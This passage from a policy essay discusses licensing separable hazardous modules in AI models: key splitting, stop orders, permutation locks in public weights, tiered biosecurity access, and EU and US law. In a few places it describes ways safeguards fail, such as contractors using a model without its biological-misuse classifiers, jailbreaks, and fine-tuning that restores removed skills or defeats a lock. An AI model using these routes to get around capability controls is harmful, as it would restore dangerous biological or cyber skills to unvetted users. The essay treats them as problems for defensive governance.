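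Suppose the health agency learns that someone has stolen the laboratory's credentials. Waiting for three holders to agree, as the rule for starting requires, would be dangerous, so any one holder should be able to sign a stop order. The servers check for stop orders every minute. When they find one, they mask the module for that account and, if no other customer is using it, erase it from memory. If an attacker has cut a server off from the network, the module stays on until the hour runs out.

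A shorter expiry time reduces this exposure but makes the service more fragile. If keys lasted only five minutes, a brief outage at three holders would cut off every laboratory. Letting one holder stop everything also invites abuse, for instance by an agency under political pressure. To limit this, a stop order could lapse after three days unless two other holders confirm it.

Revoking access is usually quick. Anthropic received the US government's June directive at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models the same day. It also acted quickly against the contractors with the API key, but they had already had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological misuse. A faster switch wouldn't have helped much in that case, because Anthropic didn't know about the access until an outsider reported it.

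### Once someone has the decrypted weights

Splitting a key controls who can decrypt the module, but not what they do afterwards. OpenAI points out in a post on secure infrastructure that model weights are files that must be decrypted to be used. Someone who copies the module while it is decrypted in a server's memory no longer needs the key. Expiry dates, stop orders and re-encrypting the original under a new key have no effect on that copy.

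Training the module gives the developer an unencrypted copy, so splitting the key restrains the developer only if it deletes every unencrypted copy, including backups. Outsiders have no good way to confirm that it has. The developer could also train a new module from the same data.

A different approach divides the module so that no single party has all of it. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024), several servers each hold some of a model's layers, and they can't reconstruct the whole model as long as at least one server stays honest. An outside body that held some of the layers could revoke access by refusing to compute them.

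Splitting a model's weights between two parties isn't enough to keep each part secret. *SLIP* (2024) considers two parties who each hold part of a weight matrix and add their results together. If one party sees enough inputs and combined outputs, it can solve for the whole matrix and subtract its own part to get the other's. *SLIP* adds a protocol that provably prevents this. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, researchers don't yet know how well such privately held parts would withstand theft in large language models.

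### A lock inside public weights

Publishing a model with a masked module normally gives the module to everyone. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, try to avoid this by making the switch a secret key. The key is a list of swaps that moves certain neurons and attention heads, about 5% of the parameters, to different places in the network. The model runs as an ordinary public model until someone applies the key, which rearranges the same parameters to give the model an extra skill.

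The developer has to pretrain the model to work in both arrangements, which can add as little as 5% to the computation required. The developer then trains the swappable parameters on the restricted text with the key applied, while penalising any change in the public version's behaviour. In a test with 400 invented biographies, the keyed version of a 180-million-parameter model recalled every fact, while the public version recalled none.

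El Feghali and colleagues then tried to break the lock by fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies. After 100 passes, it still couldn't recall anything from the other half. They also tried applying random parts of the key, which unlocked almost nothing until the part exceeded 90% of the key. Cutting this key into five pieces would therefore in effect require all five holders, so Shamir's method would suit it better.

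The biographies are an easier case for the lock than virology, because nobody can work out an invented person's salary from another person's. An attacker can ignore the lock and train the public version on published virology papers, as with any filtered model. El Feghali and colleagues also offer no cryptographic proof, have tested no model larger than 650 million parameters, and found that the swappable parameters are partly recognisable from their size.

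Key management is another open question, and it may be the hardest. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the key would be about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. If one authorised user published it, anyone with a copy of the model could unlock the skill, and the developer couldn't change the lock on copies already downloaded.

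## What would a licensing system have to specify?

A government could license three things. A model licence would let a developer train or release a model. A module licence would let someone hold or run one hazardous part of a model, such as its virology module. A user licence would let a particular person or organisation use that module for a stated purpose. Regulators already control medicines in a similar way, by approving the drug, licensing the pharmacy that stocks it, and requiring the patient to have a prescription.

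When a model's skills are mixed together in its weights, a regulator can license little except the whole model. The US government's June 2026 directive, for example, restricted all of Fable 5. By contrast, a developer can fingerprint a separate module, leave it out of a copy, or keep it on a few named servers, so the law can specify who may possess it. A user licence then sets a capability profile, which the provider's software applies to each request.

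User licences don't need modules, since Anthropic already lifts its classifiers for vetted customers. But if the public servers don't have the module, a jailbreak can't unlock it.

An organisation won't always need every licence. A cloud host might be allowed to store a virology module but not to query it, while a vaccine laboratory might be allowed to use the module but not to hold a copy.

### Proposals for vetted access

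Differential access, a cybersecurity strategy proposed in June 2025, aims to help defenders more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk skills widely, share riskier ones with vetted defenders, and reserve the most dangerous for a select few. They would choose defenders by how securely each could handle a model and how much other people depend on that defender. A hospital might be critical but too poorly protected to receive a powerful hacking tool. An operator could instead keep the tool, test the hospital's systems with permission, and give the hospital a list of weaknesses.

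*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, also considers what kind of access each user gets. It covers specialised biological tools and sorts them into four levels of risk.

| Risk level | Who can have the full model | Who can use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
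| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Keeping the tool on a server lowers the requirements by one level, because the host can monitor its use and stop people from removing its safeguards. A modular model could have a separate risk level for each module, so a user might need no checks to use the core model but strict checks to use the virology module.

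*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) pairs this framework with a paper in *Science* on governing biological data, by Bloomfield and colleagues. The two approaches depend on each other. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can rebuild it. The fine-tuning experiments also suggest that data is the main barrier to restoring a deleted skill, so licensing a module protects little if the data used to train it is easy to get.

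### Which skill, and how much of it

A rule has to name the skill it controls and set a threshold. Vanagas and colleagues offer a precise definition, in which a subject counts as separated from the rest of the model if

score ≤ score from guessing + tolerance

Guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points sets the limit at 30%. The public version of Qwen3.5 that Jin and colleagues made with REX scored 42.8% on hazardous biology after post-training, so it would fail. Vanagas and colleagues also require that an agreed set of probes not find the answers in the model's internal state.

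A model can pass a test showing that it lacks a dangerous skill and still relearn that skill quickly. The licensing rule should therefore specify how hard the tester must try to restore the skill, for instance by fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of relevant text. It should also require a comparison with a model that never saw the hazardous data.

Test scores measure knowledge better than skill. Carter and Butchello instead consider how someone could misuse a tool, and raise its risk level if it learned from new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. One of their medium-risk examples is a model that designs adeno-associated viruses to evade existing immunity but probably wouldn't work for other viruses. By that reasoning, a general model with the same ability might belong at a higher level.

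A threshold for a module also makes sense only if most of the skill is in the module. That seems achievable for facts about particular pathogens. But the core would probably keep much of the ability to find software flaws, so a licence for the "hacking module" would give false reassurance. The law would then have to control the whole model or rely on classifiers.

### Who can use it, for what and where

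Carter and Butchello's checks get stricter as risk increases. For ordinary legitimate users, a host would confirm an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who must have a reason for access would also show identification or take a video call, and give evidence that they belong to the scientific community. Those who must have a specific project would provide funding documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or name a colleague who could confirm the plans.

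Companies that make DNA to order often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer when an order resembles part of a pathogen.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. It argues that screening content works badly in biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, so it's better to check the person.

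Stating the permitted purpose in a licence is useful because a reviewer can compare it with the account's activity. If a laboratory licensed for influenza research starts asking about smallpox, the provider can ask why. The module can't enforce the purpose itself, because once a virology module is on, it helps with any virology question.

Users can also pool their answers. In Vanagas and colleagues' scheme, the provider states in advance which groups of users might do this, and tests whether pooling gives a group access to a subject denied to every member. A licensing rule also needs to define these groups. For example, it might treat all of one company's accounts as a group, so that two departments can't each hold half of a forbidden combination.

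A licence has to specify the sites it covers, which depend on where the module is. If the module stays with the provider, the licence has to name the data centre, but if the customer gets a copy, the licence has to cover every machine that holds one.

### Records, copies and further training

The records a rule requires should depend on how the module is switched off. A signed list of the server's files is enough if the module is deleted, but if it is masked, the inspector needs the setting for every request.

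Inspectors need the text of requests to recompute answers, but that text may reveal a laboratory's unpublished work. A rule could therefore set a retention period of several years for settings and hashes, but only a month or two for the encrypted text. Inspectors could then check recent use in detail and run simpler checks on older use.

Carter and Butchello recommend stricter sharing terms for riskier tools. The holder of a low-risk tool could pass it to other identifiable, legitimate users, but the holder of a medium- or high-risk tool couldn't pass it on at all. For the riskier tools, they suggest either a signed agreement or a protected server where researchers can work with the weights but not download them. The server is much safer, because a module may be only a few gigabytes and a signed agreement doesn't stop anyone from copying it.

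The model's answers need a different rule, because a ban on sharing them would stop a vaccine laboratory from publishing its research or telling a manufacturer what to make. The licence could allow these uses but forbid collecting answers in bulk to train another model, which could then gain the same skill outside the licensing system. Carter and Butchello note that even counting a user's queries can reveal unusual activity.

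The licence needs a term for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on even ordinary text can revive a disabled skill, as it did with REX. The term should require the provider to keep unlicensed modules off while a customer fine-tunes the model, and to test the model afterwards. This wouldn't protect a copy on the customer's own computers.

### Inspection, suspension and liability

An ordinary account doesn't show which modules are on for other users, so the law would have to give inspectors access to the weights, the logs and a comparison model, and give their agency enough staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a proposal for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. Under that proposal, the centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed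 its deadline, so the strength of the check would depend on the centre's capacity to finish on time.

Suspension works well when the module runs on the provider's server, because the provider can mask it within minutes, but it works badly once a customer has downloaded the module. Carter and Butchello warn that some version of an openly released model will probably always be available. A regulator should therefore be far more reluctant to license a downloadable copy than hosted use. Because a hosted suspension takes effect quickly, the appeal should be quick too, and someone other than the official who ordered the suspension should decide it.

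If a module leaks and someone uses it to cause harm, several parties may share the fault. The licensee may have stored the module carelessly, the developer may have published the matching core, and a third person may have joined the two. It may also be hard to prove that the attacker needed the module, since fine-tuning on published papers can restore some skills. If every licensee holds an identical file, investigators can't tell from the leaked copy which licensee it came from.

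Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that AI companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his further view that complying with AI regulation shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability. Under that approach, a court could ask whether the developer was reasonable to publish a core while many people had the module.

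### Lessons from pathogens and export control

The US rules on select agents, a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, already combine most of these terms. A laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus has to register with the government for particular agents, people, rooms and kinds of work. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The laboratory keeps an inventory, needs approval before sending the agent elsewhere, and has to report a theft or loss immediately. Inspectors can arrive without notice. If the government denies or suspends the registration, the laboratory has 30 days to appeal.

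The comparison with pathogens no longer holds once a customer has the weights. A stolen vial is missing from the inventory, but copying a file removes nothing. Growing pathogens takes equipment and skill, while anyone can copy a module perfectly in seconds. Officials can watch a laboratory destroy its vials and have some confidence that nothing is left, but watching a customer delete a file doesn't rule out other copies. The list of select agents also names organisms, whereas a module contains knowledge, and virology has no clear line at which knowledge becomes hazardous.

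For a hosted module, the comparison works better. Only a few data centres hold the file, so inspectors have few places to visit. The provider is like the registered laboratory, and the user is like a doctor who sends in samples and gets back results.

Export rules cover knowledge as well as objects. Under the US "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's own country, unless the person is a permanent resident. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, so the rules can already permit one laboratory's project without permitting everyone's.

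But nationality is a poor guide to whether a virologist is dangerous, and the rules generally don't cover published technology. A company might need a licence to share a module with one foreign colleague but not to publish it for the whole world. Exempting published technology makes sense when the knowledge is already public and can't be withdrawn. For a module nobody has released yet, the exemption creates a perverse incentive to publish, so a licensing law would have to control publication.

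### The law in December 2026

No law in the European Union, California or New York has a specific rule on removable capabilities. Some existing duties would still affect them.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest that presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Deleting a virology module probably wouldn't be enough, since the rest of the model might still match them.

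A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then only for the modification. This threshold is a poor fit for modules, because a company could add or restore a hazardous skill with far less compute. FlexOlmo's added experts each trained on 50 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for the public model. *Deep Ignorance* tried to restore a filtered skill with 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the pretraining total.

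The original developer has no such threshold. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission treats any further training by that developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer added a virology module after release, this wouldn't create a new model, but the developer's continuing duties would cover the module.

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists filtered training data and staged access among the code's examples of safety measures. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that developers will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art. Modules are still a research technique, but if they become an established safeguard, that clause could push developers to adopt them.

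The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is a small team to evaluate whole models, let alone track which modules are on for each customer.

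California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new or substantially modified models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Under SB 53, a developer might have to publish a new report when it adds a module, if the addition counts as a substantial modification. Stolen weights count as a critical incident under SB 53 only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a stolen virology module until someone had used it to cause harm. By contrast, a laboratory that loses a vial of a select agent has to report it at once.

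Compliance with the June federal executive order is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law based on five principles, none of which covers removable capabilities: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes the plan as close to a licence to train. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber and other risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei prefers capability limits to limits on computing power. Capability limits would suit models with modules, because the agency could judge the core and the full model separately. But the plan controls developers and doesn't specify which customers may use a skill.

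David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new laws had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president could still veto a bill.

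### A laboratory in Nairobi applies

Suppose a vaccine laboratory with 15 staff in Nairobi is studying a new virus and wants to use an American company's virology module. Today the company, perhaps with the US government, would decide under its own terms whether to grant access. Under a licensing law, the application might go as follows.

The laboratory asks to use the module on the company's servers. The regulator has put the module at Carter and Butchello's highest level, so hosted users have to prove their identity and give a reason. Five of the six scientists who will use it have published research. The sixth is a new doctoral student, so a reviewer calls her supervisor instead of rejecting her automatically. If the laboratory had asked for a copy of the weights, it would also have had to document the project, and the regulator would have had good reason to refuse because it could never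 be sure of getting the copy back.

The reviewer then checks the export rules. Two of the six team members are Ugandan. If the module's answers contain controlled technology, sharing them with these two in Nairobi could count as a further export to Uganda. A licence that covered only Kenya might exclude them, so the regulator names all six people and both countries on the licence.

The licence lasts a year and covers only the virology module for this one project, so the hacking module stays off. The scientists can publish their results and share them with a manufacturer, but they can't use the model's answers to train another model. When they fine-tune the model on their own measurements, the company keeps the virology module off.

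American inspectors can't enter a laboratory in Kenya without permission. They don't need to go there to check the module, because it never leaves the company's data centre. But to find out whether the vaccine project is real and the laboratory is safe, they would have to rely on Kenyan authorities or the laboratory's own biosafety committee.

Four months later, the account sends ten times its usual number of queries in one night. The company masks the module for that account within minutes and asks for an explanation. The student had started a large batch of analyses before going home. The laboratory sends the records, and an independent reviewer restores access two days later. A month-long appeal during an outbreak could have done more harm than the misuse the suspension was meant to prevent.

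### Small laboratories, large firms and free models

The Nairobi laboratory's application succeeds because a person looked at it. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some of their interviewees also doubted that foreign scientists would trust a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests could expose them to intimidation or funding cuts.

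Flexible criteria, human reviewers and free or cheap access would help. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, wants clear and objective criteria set in advance for its own planned AI system, so that responsible users anywhere can get access. Objective criteria prevent favouritism but can exclude an unusual applicant whom a sensible reviewer would accept. A reasonable compromise is to admit anyone who meets the published criteria and let a reviewer accept other evidence from those who don't.

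Reviewing applications needn't take a large staff. If 3,000 laboratories applied each year and each application took four hours to review, the reviews would take 12,000 hours, the work of about seven full-time reviewers. Hosted access can be fairer than giving everyone the weights, because a small laboratory may not have the computers or engineers to run a large model.

Sacks objects that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses running many small custom models can't. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $10 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October Sacks also objected to a draft bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations,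 which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

This is a serious problem for model licences, but module licences could reduce it. A company whose model has no advanced virology wouldn't need a virology licence, however much computing power it used, while a small company with a dangerous biological model would need one. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise. But small companies would lose the saving if they all had to pay for expensive tests to prove that their models lack the skill. A regulator could exempt models that are clearly too weak, and publicly funded testers could check the rest.

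Open-weight models are the hardest problem for any licensing system. If one is as good at virology as the licensed module, the licence burdens honest laboratories but stops hardly anyone else. The EU applies its main safety duties to open models with systemic risk, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and developers outside the EU may ignore its rules.

A licence can still give defenders time to fix software or prepare vaccines while the controlled module is ahead of what is freely available. The regulator would need to compare the module with public models regularly and relax the controls when they no longer make a difference. It should do this separately for each skill, since a public model might catch up at finding software flaws long before it could match a virology module built on unpublished experiments.
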